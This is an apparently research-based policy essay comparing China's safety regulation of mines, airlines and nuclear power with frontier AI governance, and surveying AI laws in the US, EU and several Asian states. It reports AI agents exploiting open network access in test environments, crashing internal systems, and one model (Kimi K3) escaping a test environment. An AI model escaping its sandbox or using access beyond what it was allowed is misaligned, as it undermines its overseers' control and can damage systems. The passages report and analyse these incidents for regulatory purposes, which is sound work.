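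In Chinese developers' technical papers, Colville found some frank accounts of agents that exploited network access left open in their test environments and, in some cases, crashed the company's internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident at another organisation. In outside testing, Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Luz Ding and Anderson.

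A developer that wants to be open may not be free to decide what it publishes. Z.AI kept a public list of the software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said included only flaws already known to the public. It later removed the list from its website and announced that future findings would appear in state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules govern how companies disclose such flaws, so Z.AI may have had little choice. There are good security reasons to control when flaws become public, but the list had also let outsiders see what an open-weight model could do.

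## Safety regulation in China's mines, airlines and nuclear plants

China has regulated mines, airlines and nuclear plants for decades, and their records show what companies did when safety rules cost them money. No AI disaster has yet shown how Chinese developers and officials behave when one of their systems kills people. Coal mines killed thousands of workers a year in the early 2000s, while Chinese airlines went from among the world's most dangerous to among the safest.

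### The dispute over authoritarian safety

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), an essay by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, begins with the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. While the superpowers worried about nuclear war, a badly designed Soviet power station released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb. Drexel and Kelley blame simple safety failures made worse by authoritarian mishandling, and expect AI accidents in China to follow the same pattern.

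Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* gives their reasons. About four in five Chinese people are more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. Kelley said she was less concerned about the optimism itself than about its causes: a loose safety culture, a history of mishandled crises, and censorship that makes the public forget past disasters. The authorities harassed or detained people who raised the alarm about SARS, Covid-19 and HIV in donated blood, so others have little reason to speak up. Drexel favours limiting China's access to the most dangerous capabilities, partly through the chip restrictions that some Chinese developers blame for their limited safety testing.

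Jeffrey Ding disagrees that an AI accident is most likely in China. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation that funds this research, he accepted that the view has a reasonable basis, because a free press, citizens' groups and democratic institutions make it harder for companies and governments to hide safety violations. But China's civil aviation and nuclear power industries have very good safety records without these checks, and often lead the world on safety measures. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was helping India improve airline safety, it pointed to China as a model.

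Both sides choose examples that suit their argument. Drexel and Kelley cite the Covid-19 outbreak and He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos, while Ding began with industries whose good safety records seemed puzzling. Democracies have also had serious accidents, including Three Mile Island in the United States, Fukushima in Japan and the Bhopal gas leak in India, so a list of Chinese disasters can't show that AI accidents are more likely in China than elsewhere. Coal mining is more useful evidence because researchers can compare mines that had the same national government but different supervision.

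### Who supervises the mines

In 2007 China produced 41.1% of the world's coal and the United States 18.7% (Jia and Nie, 2011, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*). At least 3,598 people died in Chinese coal mines that year, against 34 in American ones. For the same amount of coal, about 48 times as many people died in Chinese mines as in American ones.

The two economists explain many of these deaths by collusion between mine owners and local officials. A mine can use safe methods or cheaper, more dangerous ones, and it needs local permission for the dangerous ones. In a simplified version of their model, an official accepts a bribe if

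*B + T > m × p × R*

where *B* is the bribe, *T* is the extra tax revenue from higher output, *p* is the chance of a fatal accident, *m* is the chance that higher authorities find out about it, and *R* is what the official would lose by being punished. Suppose that *p* is 10%, *m* is 50% and *R* is 20 million yuan. The official's expected loss is then 1 million yuan, so a bribe of 1.5 million is worth taking. If journalists or inspectors make discovery certain, the expected loss doubles and the same bribe is too small, unless the extra tax revenue makes up the difference.

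In one such bargain, local officials in Nandan county, in southern China, helped a mine owner hide a flood that killed 81 miners in July 2001. The head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

Jia and Nie tested the model using a change in who ran the main state-owned mines. The central government handed management of these mines to the provinces in March 1998 and took back safety supervision in February 2001. They compared provincial death rates from 1998 to 2000 with those from 1995 to 1997 and from 2001 to 2005, and found that rates rose sharply in the decentralised years. Death rates tended to be lower where production was higher, so higher output does not explain the rise.

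Jia and Nie also collected biographies of all 71 provincial vice-governors who oversaw industrial safety during the period. Bribery requires trust, so officials should find it easier to collude in their home province. In the decentralised years, death rates were about twice as high where the vice-governor was a native of the province. Provinces with more newspapers per person had lower death rates, even though the state controlled the papers. Jia and Nie call the newspaper result very preliminary, but it suggests that even a censored press can help central leaders watch local officials.

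Every province decentralised at the same time, so another national change in those years might have raised death rates. The comparison between native and outside vice-governors is more convincing because both groups experienced the same national changes. The abstract of the published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), is more cautious than the draft and describes decentralisation only as correlated with higher death rates.

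### Connected executives and worker deaths

In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied stock-market-listed companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted 1,332 worker deaths, relying mostly on company and government reports. They classed a company as politically connected if one of its top managers had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of at least that rank.

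Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. They were also larger and had more state ownership, so Fisman and Wang controlled for size, state ownership, profits, industry, province and year. Connected companies still had about 0.05 more deaths a year per 1,000 employees, a rate two to three times that of other companies. The gap was similar when Fisman and Wang compared the same company in years with and without a connected executive.

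Fisman and Wang's findings did not change when they controlled for state ownership, so personal connections can matter even where the state holds few shares. Records of the state's shareholdings in an AI company would not show these connections.

Connections seemed to protect companies only before an accident. Among companies that gained or lost a connected executive, the press reported no major safety violations at connected companies in years without a death, compared with violations in 4.6% of such years at unconnected companies. A difference that large could arise by chance about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence on its own. In years with a death, the rates were almost the same, at 16% and 15.8%.

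Investors also seemed to think that an accident ended the protection. Over the next 30 trading days, share prices fell over 8 percentage points more at connected companies than at unconnected ones. Connected executives often left in the following year, but in 19 of the 26 cases they took senior jobs at other companies. Their careers suffered little, which may help explain why they had not been more careful.

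Fines were too small to change this because the national limit for a company was 300,000 yuan. The serious threat was closure, as it is under the companion AI rules. That threat deters very little if an official with a well-connected friend at the company would never order a closure.

### Promotion and death targets

Before 2004, provincial officials' promotions depended on economic growth. In 2004, the central government began setting each province a yearly limit on accidental deaths, known as a death ceiling. Many provinces then adopted "No safety, no promotion" rules, which tied the promotions of safety regulators and other local officials to meeting their targets. Guangdong was the first, in 2005, but 11 of the 31 provincial governments still had no such rule by mid-2014.

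Fisman and Wang's study of listed companies found lower death rates under these promotion rules, mainly at politically connected companies. Officials who had been protecting those companies now had a personal reason to inspect them. However, pollution fines at the same companies also fell, which suggests they may have used their influence to avoid environmental rules instead. Provinces with large coal industries were more likely to adopt the promotion rules, so other differences between provinces may account for part of the result.

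*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling, which suggests that officials also manipulated the numbers. If a province has a ceiling of 100 and 102 people die, its officials have a strong reason to leave out two deaths. The programme still had some real effect, as accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone who sets such targets should expect inspectors both to make workplaces safer and to manipulate their results.

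In *Race to Safety*, Shi and Xi used quarterly figures from 163 coal-producing cities between 2001 and 2011 and found that officials competed with one another on safety. A city's coal deaths tended to fall when deaths fell in the other coal cities of its province. Nearby cities in different provinces showed no such link, even though they could sell to the same markets and learn from each other. The likely reason is that a provincial government compares its own cities when it decides whom to promote.

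The link grew stronger after 2005, when the central government toughened penalties for officials who neglected safety. It also grew stronger as a party congress approached. It was weaker in cities whose leaders had been born locally, which fits Jia and Nie's finding about native vice-governors. Shi and Xi also checked whether under-reporting had caused the pattern and concluded that it probably had not.

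They say this kind of competition works only if superiors have a concrete, reliable measure of safety and care about it when deciding promotions. Coal mining met both conditions, because deaths are easy to count and public anger over them had become a political problem.

### Why mine deaths fell

Official figures show nearly 7,000 coal-mine deaths in 2002 and 225 in 2020, a fall of more than 95%. In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (2021), the Australian historian Tim Wright considers it almost certain that safety really improved. If the 2002 figure was accurate, officials in 2020 would have had to conceal about 30 of every 31 deaths to invent the whole decline. Concealment on a smaller scale is likely, but it would not change the conclusion much.

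Economic modernization is one explanation for the fall in coal-mining deaths. As a country grows richer, miners can find safer jobs, so mines have to offer better conditions to keep them. Profitable mines can also afford better ventilation and machines that take workers away from the coal face. Wright thinks China's level of development, its labour market and the industry's financial health all mattered, but he judges that the state's commitment and policies were central, at least to how fast and how far deaths fell.

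The timing supports him. China grew richer throughout the late 1990s, yet Jia and Nie found that death rates rose after the provinces took over the mines. Deaths began to fall steadily in 2003, after the central government took back supervision. Rising income alone cannot explain both changes, though it may have made the policies easier to carry out, since closing a dangerous mine causes less hardship when its workers can find factory jobs.

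Coal mining therefore gives some support to the idea that development brings safety. But the improvement came because central leaders found the deaths embarrassing and made local officials' careers depend on reducing them, not through the independent courts and free press on which modernization theory relies. Leaders could make a similar decision about AI without waiting for China to become richer, but they could also reverse it if they lost interest.

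### The Shanxi explosion of May 2026

On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi, China's main coal province, killed 82 people. The death toll was more than a third of the total China reported for all its coal mines in 2020. KNBA's *Deadliest coal mine explosion in China in years kills at least 82* (2026) reports that the national mine regulator had listed Liushenyu as disaster-prone in 2024 because of its high gas content. State media said the mine's blueprints did not match its real layout, which slowed the rescue.

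The mine's operator seems to have misled regulators in several ways. Shafaqna's *Preliminary investigation of China's deadly mining disaster* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that early inquiries found unmarked tunnels, lost trackers and false doors. The Greek news site Newsit, citing Chinese state media, adds that twice as many people were underground as the company had recorded, and that regulators had punished the operator twice in 2025 for safety violations. Regulators knew the mine was dangerous and its owner broke rules, but it kept operating.

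The central government responded as the research on connected companies would suggest. *China's State Council sets up team to investigate Shanxi coal mine explosion* (People's Daily Online) reports that the State Council's team would examine local authorities and regulators as well as the company. The team included the Shanxi provincial government, so it had a part in investigating officials below it and perhaps its own failings.

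Investigations of officials soon followed. Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026) reported on 7 June that three county officials were under investigation. Three days later, Xinhua's *Emergency official under investigation after fatal north China coal mine explosion* (2026) reported that the deputy head of the province's emergency management department was too. In July the party's anti-corruption body announced that it was investigating Hu Haijun, the director of the national mine regulator's Shanxi bureau, but gave no details of the suspected offences, according to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026).

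Hu's case complicates the lesson about centralisation because Hu's bureau belongs to the national regulator. If the allegations prove true, central control did not prevent dishonesty in that local office. The disaster also shows how a company can satisfy a regulator on paper while running its mine differently from what it reports. Still, one disaster does not negate two decades of improvement, and officials may have allowed the worst abuses at only a few mines.

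An AI developer could similarly submit one version of a model for filing and release another, or test a model with filters that it later removes. Inspectors would have to test the version the public uses. Mine inspectors at least know that a tunnel missing from a map is a violation, whereas AI inspectors would often have no agreed list of what to look for.

### How airlines and nuclear plants became safer

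Chinese airlines had a bad reputation in the 1990s. *Flying High*, an article from the Beijing business school CKGSB, quotes a description of their frequent pilot errors, unreliable maintenance and erratic government oversight. After a major overhaul in the early 2000s, many came to rank among the world's safest.

Ding argues that a crash hurts every airline's reputation by making passengers more nervous about flying, so careful airlines have a reason to help careless ones improve. Nuclear operators have a similar incentive, and after Chernobyl they formed an international association to compare their safety performance. A badly run plant may submit honest figures if only other operators will see how it ranks, but it would not if newspapers could print them. Ding calls this private naming and shaming, and thinks it works better than public criticism in these industries.

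In China, pilots and technicians were afraid to report mistakes because they expected punishment. American regulators had dealt with this fear by protecting people who reported. According to some of Ding's early interviews, Chinese regulators instead increased the punishment for staying silent. Both methods led to strict reporting.

Punishing people for hiding mistakes works only when regulators have a good chance of finding out. If a pilot faced a 10,000 yuan penalty for admitting a mistake and a 30,000 yuan penalty for hiding it, hiding it would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was below a third. A flight recorder makes discovery much more likely because it records what the crew did with the controls.

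Ding presents the role of industry associations as an early hypothesis. The associations' secrecy makes it hard to check, and other explanations are plausible. Chinese airlines fly mostly Boeing and Airbus aircraft, so they benefited from foreign engineering whether or not other airlines pressed them to be safer. Chinese regulators were also willing to slow the industry down. Zheng Lei, quoted by CKGSB, thinks the aviation authority's standards may be too strict because they limit the number of flights. If strict regulation explains most of the airlines' safety record, peer pressure among AI developers would be a poor substitute for it.

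The nuclear record is harder to interpret because severe accidents are rare. If an average reactor had a severe accident once in 7,000 years of operation, a country with 50 such reactors would have about a 93% chance of getting through a decade without one. If its reactors were twice as dangerous, the chance would still be about 87%. The fact that China has not had a severe accident is therefore weak evidence of how careful its operators are. Smaller faults and unplanned shutdowns are better evidence because they happen often enough to compare.

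Foreign disasters can also change policy. Lam, Cheung and colleagues, in *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Post-Fukushima*, found that the Chinese government's concern about nuclear accidents rose sharply after the 2011 disaster in Japan. They relied partly on newspaper coverage, which can be better evidence of what leaders wanted people to read than of what plant managers did. But the government also stopped approving new nuclear plants for well over a year, even though it wanted many more of them.

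### The crash report that China has not published

Good private reporting can exist alongside public secrecy. In March 2022 a China Eastern Airlines jet crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. By May 2026 Chinese regulators had published no full report and had given no update for more than two years, according to AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off*. The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash* reports that the regulators cited national security as the reason.

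The public learned more because Boeing, an American company, had made the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board had helped read the flight recorder, and it released its data in May 2026 after a freedom-of-information request. The data showed that someone had moved both engines' fuel switches to the cutoff position in flight. This strengthened the theory that someone had crashed the plane deliberately, though investigators have published no final conclusion.

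The case supports part of Drexel and Kelley's argument. Officials withheld information about a disaster, and other airlines might have learned from it about pilots' mental health or cockpit security. The case is weaker evidence that secrecy makes flying dangerous, since Chinese airlines had kept a strong safety record for many years under the same political system. Regulators may also have shared more with airlines than with the public.

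An AI accident might be easier to conceal than a plane crash, because no American manufacturer would have a right to join an investigation of a Chinese developer's internal systems. If a model escaped from a test environment and damaged only the company's own computers, outsiders might never hear about it unless the developer described it in a technical paper.

### Comparing these industries with AI

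| Feature | Coal mines | Airlines and nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible deaths | Frequent, though owners sometimes hid them | Rare; an airliner crash is very hard to hide | No known mass-casualty accident at a Chinese developer |
| Countable incidents | Deaths per year or per tonne of coal | Faults and near misses, in a standard form | No agreed measure; developers hold most of the records |
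| Shared reputation | Weak, because buyers seldom ask which mine is safe | Strong across borders | Mixed, because one company's failure can help a rival |
| Foreign help | Limited | Extensive, from manufacturers and industry associations | Outsiders can test open weights, but rivalry limits cooperation |
| Officials' incentives | Growth until 2004, then growth and death limits | Strict safety supervision, even at some cost to growth | Wide adoption, with little credit for preventing severe harm |

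*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people. It cites a 1975 American estimate that a nuclear accident could kill up to 3,000 people soon afterwards. Severity is a good reason to regulate AI strictly, but the methods used in those industries may not work for AI. Aviation regulators learn mostly from small failures that precede crashes, so AI regulators would need to learn about similar failures before a disaster.

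Such failures have already happened, including Kimi K3's escape from a test environment in Britain. Regulators could require developers to report every one on a standard form. They should be careful about copying the death ceilings, though, because an official with a limit of five reported escapes a year would have a reason to discourage a sixth report. Officials manipulated even the death counts, and deaths are harder to hide than an entry in a developer's log.

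China's way of encouraging pilots to report could be easier to copy. Chinese rules already require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state. Regulators could extend this duty to dangerous behaviour in AI tests and punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself. However, developers control their own logs, and AI models have no equivalent of an independent flight recorder. The threat of punishment would be much more credible if regulators required developers to keep tamper-proof test records and inspected some of those records without warning.

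Shared reputation is a less reliable source of pressure on AI developers. A bank that stops trusting Moonshot's Kimi can switch to Alibaba's Qwen, so Alibaba could gain from Moonshot's mistake. If foreign governments or customers began to reject Chinese models as a group, Alibaba would have a reason to press Moonshot to improve, much as a careful airline presses a careless one.

Public promises have not created that pressure. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, MiniMax, Zhipu and the start-up 01.AI promised to set limits on severe risks and publish safety frameworks. None of the three had done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Eight of the 20 companies that signed had also failed to publish a framework, so the problem was not confined to China. A closed group in which engineers compared test results might get further, because a company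 could admit a weakness without journalists or competitors publicizing it. However, the public could not check the group's work and would have to trust it.

Foreign help with safety will be harder for Chinese AI developers to get than for Chinese airlines. Boeing wants the airlines to fly safely because it sells them aircraft, but OpenAI gains little by making Moonshot's models safer. Safety knowledge may also help a rival build more capable models, and China's travel controls make it harder for researchers to meet. Still, governments can cooperate on a narrow danger even when they distrust each other. Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines cases in which nuclear powers helped other states, including rivals, prevent accidents with nuclear weapons. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 also show that outsiders can find problems in an open model without being invited into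 the company that developed it.

The coal studies are most relevant to officials' incentives. AI Plus rewards local leaders for getting more people to use AI, just as the old promotion system rewarded them for growth. Local offices also do much of the enforcement. Jia and Nie's findings suggest that officials who want a local developer to succeed may be poorly placed to decide whether its model is safe. A national team could test the few models that pose frontier risks, while local offices continue to handle ordinary filings. China made a similar change in workplace safety in 2001, when it created a national regulator so that ministries responsible for output would no longer also oversee safety. Hu's case shows that the national team would also need outside checks.

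Another mining policy would be simple to adopt for AI. According to Fisman and Wang, China has required coal companies to set aside money for safety since 2004, and the amount averaged just over 1% of revenue. At that rate, Z.AI would have set aside about $1 million from its 2025 revenue of $105 million. That could pay for some outside tests of its main models, but regulators would have to check that the company did not spend the money on the content filters it already needed for filing.

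## How developers respond in other countries

China's mines and airlines operated under a single political system, so their records can't show whether companies elsewhere would have responded differently to the same rules. Comparing China with the United States alone would not settle this, because the two countries differ in income, political system, market structure and the content of their AI rules. Comparing more places helps to separate these conditions. South Korea and Taiwan built their industries as developmental states and then became democracies. Singapore is richer than almost every democracy, but one party has governed it since 1959. Japan and the European Union are both rich and democratic but regulate AI very differently, and India is a democracy much poorer than China.

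### Voluntary promises in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks. All five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and have published the safety frameworks that those commitments call for.

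Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had pledged in various forms to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, but by mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges. In February 2026 Anthropic turned several binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, without promising to follow them alone. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, and this would be as true in China as in the United States.

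The US federal government still relies mainly on cooperation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of software flaws on its own, led the White House to consider compulsory reviews before release. The order that followed in June made the reviews voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI, the federal testing centre, examine their models before release.

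American officials can also act abruptly, as they did in June when they barred foreign nationals from Mythos and its successor, Fable. Anthropic had earlier refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The federal government can therefore pressure companies in some of the same ways as the Chinese state, but a company can refuse it in public and stay in business.

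### The state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, in September 2024. It would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it cautious support, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed it.

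Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new bill as much narrower, and the state Senate had passed it by 37 votes to 0. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators but removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

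California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers whose corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

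New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version required outside evaluations, but legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the final text of March 2026 adopted California's thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state has already opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois went further with a law, signed on 6 July, that requires the largest developers to undergo an audit every year, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026).

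Developers disagreed about these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes OpenAI and Meta as softly supportive, though the Future of Life Institute found no public stance from either. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body that includes Google and Meta, opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic already let outsiders test their models, so compulsory audits probably add less to their costs than to some rivals'. Differences between political systems cannot explain this split, because all these companies are subject to the same courts and legislatures.

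### Whether the American laws changed anything

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large. California also lacks the CAC's power to take a service offline, so the penalties alone would not worry a company the size of Google.

SB 53 is fairly easy to comply with because it mostly requires what the leading developers were already doing. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. American developers' compliance with SB 53 would therefore be weak evidence that the law changed their conduct.

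The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that such laws hold developers to their existing safety commitments. This is an improvement, since a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine. But each company writes its own framework and can legally weaken a promise as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

Companies' preparations for reporting incidents are better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic published a compliance document that describes how it will identify incidents and report them under California's law and the EU's. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, although California law already required it to report the most serious incidents. A company can obey the law without such a policy, but it is more likely to miss a deadline.

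*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats California's SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. That is a modest but sensible standard for judging a law less than a year old. The report argues that the state still needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

### Lobbying, lawsuits and elections

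A developer that dislikes a US state's rules can turn to the federal government, much as a Chinese developer might look for a friendlier ministry. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all argued for national rules in place of state ones. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. President Trump then ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic opposed efforts in 2025 to override state laws, though it says it would prefer a federal law.

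Companies and their founders also spend money on elections. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped set up Leading the Future with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group opposes what it calls burdensome regulation, including compulsory safety tests before release. It has raised more than $125 million and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties.

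On 29 December 2025, xAI sued over another Californian law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*, xAI argues that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

American companies often cite China in disputes over safety regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a submission in which OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri replies that leads in AI do not last long enough to justify giving up safety rules, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a good objection to promises of a permanent lead, but it is less persuasive to a company that would profit from being ahead for six months.

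### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

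The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral as signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba took no public position. Meta's refusal is not evasion, because a developer can obey the Act without signing the code.

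Companies bargained hard before the EU's AI Act passed. OpenAI lobbied to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict duties unless someone adapted them for risky uses, and Meta asked for exemptions for open-source models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but it stayed. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) notes that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, openly pressed for exemptions that would help the French company Mistral. A democratic government can therefore also protect a national champion from regulation, though it is harder to do so quietly.

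In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years. They got some of what they wanted. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new EU regulation, 2026/1744, revised the schedule for several duties on high-risk systems. Those duties mostly concern uses of AI in areas such as hiring and education. The rules for general-purpose models were already in force, so the delay helped frontier developers less than it helped the companies that use their products.

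Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called the EU's AI Act far from ideal but workable. Mistral still had no published safety framework in June 2026. It may have told officials more than the public, because the EU's code of practice lets companies send a full framework to the AI Office and publish only a summary. Outsiders also can't fully see what Chinese developers report to regulators.

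The largest Chinese models, trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, are above the EU's threshold but well below California's. The Act applies to anyone who puts such a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and its exemption for open models does not cover those in the large-scale risk group. A Chinese start-up that sells in Europe may therefore have to produce a risk assessment for the EU that no binding rule requires in China.

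### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines industrial policy with binding duties. Providers of services that could affect people's lives, safety or rights must tell users that the services use AI and document the risks. Developers of models above a computing threshold have further safety duties. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

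Enforcement is the lightest part of the Act, partly because industry complained. Disruptive Competition Project's *Balancing Risk and Innovation* objects to the computing threshold, the requirement that foreign companies appoint a local agent, and the possibility of on-site inspections. The project belongs to CCIA, so it represents American companies as much as Korean ones. In April 2025, lawmakers from the Democratic Party, which won the presidency that June, proposed delaying some provisions. Korean start-ups were also worried, and 98% of AI start-ups in a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey said they were not ready to comply.

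The Korean state still picks companies to support. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build national AI models and gave them access to computing power. It dropped two of them in January 2026, including one led by the internet company Naver, whose model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. A developmental state is supposed to select and drop companies in this way, but the contest mainly tested performance and independence from foreign models, so it gave the teams little reason to spend more on safety.

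Naver published a safety framework in 2024, before South Korea passed its AI law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the framework alongside those of the leading American developers. Naver had also signed the Seoul commitments at a summit its own government hosted, so national prestige may have encouraged it.

Taiwan passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025, after years of postponement. The Act sets out principles such as transparency and fairness and leaves risk classification to later rules. The draft that the Disruptive Competition Project reviewed imposed few duties on companies beyond labelling or disclosing AI-generated content. Taiwan's strength is in making chips, and it has no frontier model developer, so there is almost no developer response to observe.

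South Korea and Taiwan became democracies and kept their industrial policy, so a developmental state can do both, but neither case shows that democracy makes developers careful. South Korea's binding AI law came nearly four decades after its transition to democracy, in response to a new technology, and elected politicians promptly looked for ways to soften it.

### Singapore, Japan and India

Singapore relies largely on voluntary tools. It published a model governance framework in 2019 and later a testing toolkit, AI Verify, which companies can use to check their own systems. In January 2026 it added a framework for AI agents. The government has also committed S$1 billion over five years to AI. Google and Microsoft supported the government's early governance work, which required little of them and let them influence it.

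Singapore's government takes a mild approach to AI but still regulates online content. A 2019 law lets ministers order corrections to statements they consider false, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Singapore therefore has less need for a filing system like China's. It also wants foreign companies to set up there, and strict rules for AI alone could put them off.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties for private companies. Prabhakar and colleagues note that it relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. This closely resembles the administrative guidance that Japan's trade ministry used decades ago, so companies may comply even without fines.

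India has relied mostly on guidelines. In March 2024 its IT ministry told companies to get permission before releasing untested models, but start-ups protested and the ministry withdrew the requirement within two weeks. In February 2026 the government required labels on AI-generated media. India dropped its permission requirement much faster than China has softened any of its rules, although the Indian requirement was only an advisory of doubtful legal force.

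### Regime, market structure and the content of rules

| Case | Income | Regime | State role in industry | Main AI rules | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Just below the high-income line | One-party state | Plans, funds, buys from and partly owns developers | Binding, mostly on content | Comply or withdraw products; bargain in private |
| United States | High | Democracy | Large customer; controls exports | Binding in some states, voluntary at federal level | Publish frameworks; lobby, sue and fund campaigns |
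| European Union | High | Democracies | Subsidies; France backs Mistral | Binding Act with a voluntary code | Most big developers sign; Meta refuses; industry wins some delays |
| South Korea | High | Democracy since 1987 | Picks and equips national model teams | Binding, with fines postponed | Ask for delay; Naver publishes a framework |
| Taiwan | High | Democracy since the 1990s | Supports chips and research | Law of general principles | Almost none to observe |
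| Singapore | High | Elections with one dominant party | Funds computing and adoption | Largely voluntary | Large companies join official schemes |
| Japan | High | Democracy | Funds computing; guides companies | Law without penalties for companies | Little to resist |
| India | Lower-middle | Democracy | Subsidises computing | Mostly guidelines; compulsory labels | Start-ups protest and defeat a permission rule |

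Neither a country's income nor its political system predicts whether it has binding AI rules. The EU and Japan are both rich and democratic, but only the EU threatens developers with large fines. China makes developers register their chatbots before launch, while Singapore, which also restricts political competition, does not.

Political regime best explains how openly developers resist regulation. xAI can sue California, Meta can refuse to sign a European code, and OpenAI's co-founder can pay for election campaigns. Chinese companies also win softer rules, but mostly in private, and they have no elections to influence. Companies therefore differ more in how they bargain than in whether they succeed. California's legislature removed outside evaluations from SB 53, and the CAC removed its retraining deadline from the generative AI rules, but outsiders know far more about who asked for the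 Californian change.

Market structure affects how much AI companies can demand from their governments. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, estimates that companies with large stakes in AI account for about 38% of the value of listed companies in the United States, against 23% in China. (Both figures include a few large private companies, such as OpenAI and ByteDance, but the Chinese figure leaves out Huawei.) An American politician who threatens these companies also threatens many voters' pensions. But Chinese companies are also important to their government, and a share of the stock market is a crude measure of political influence.

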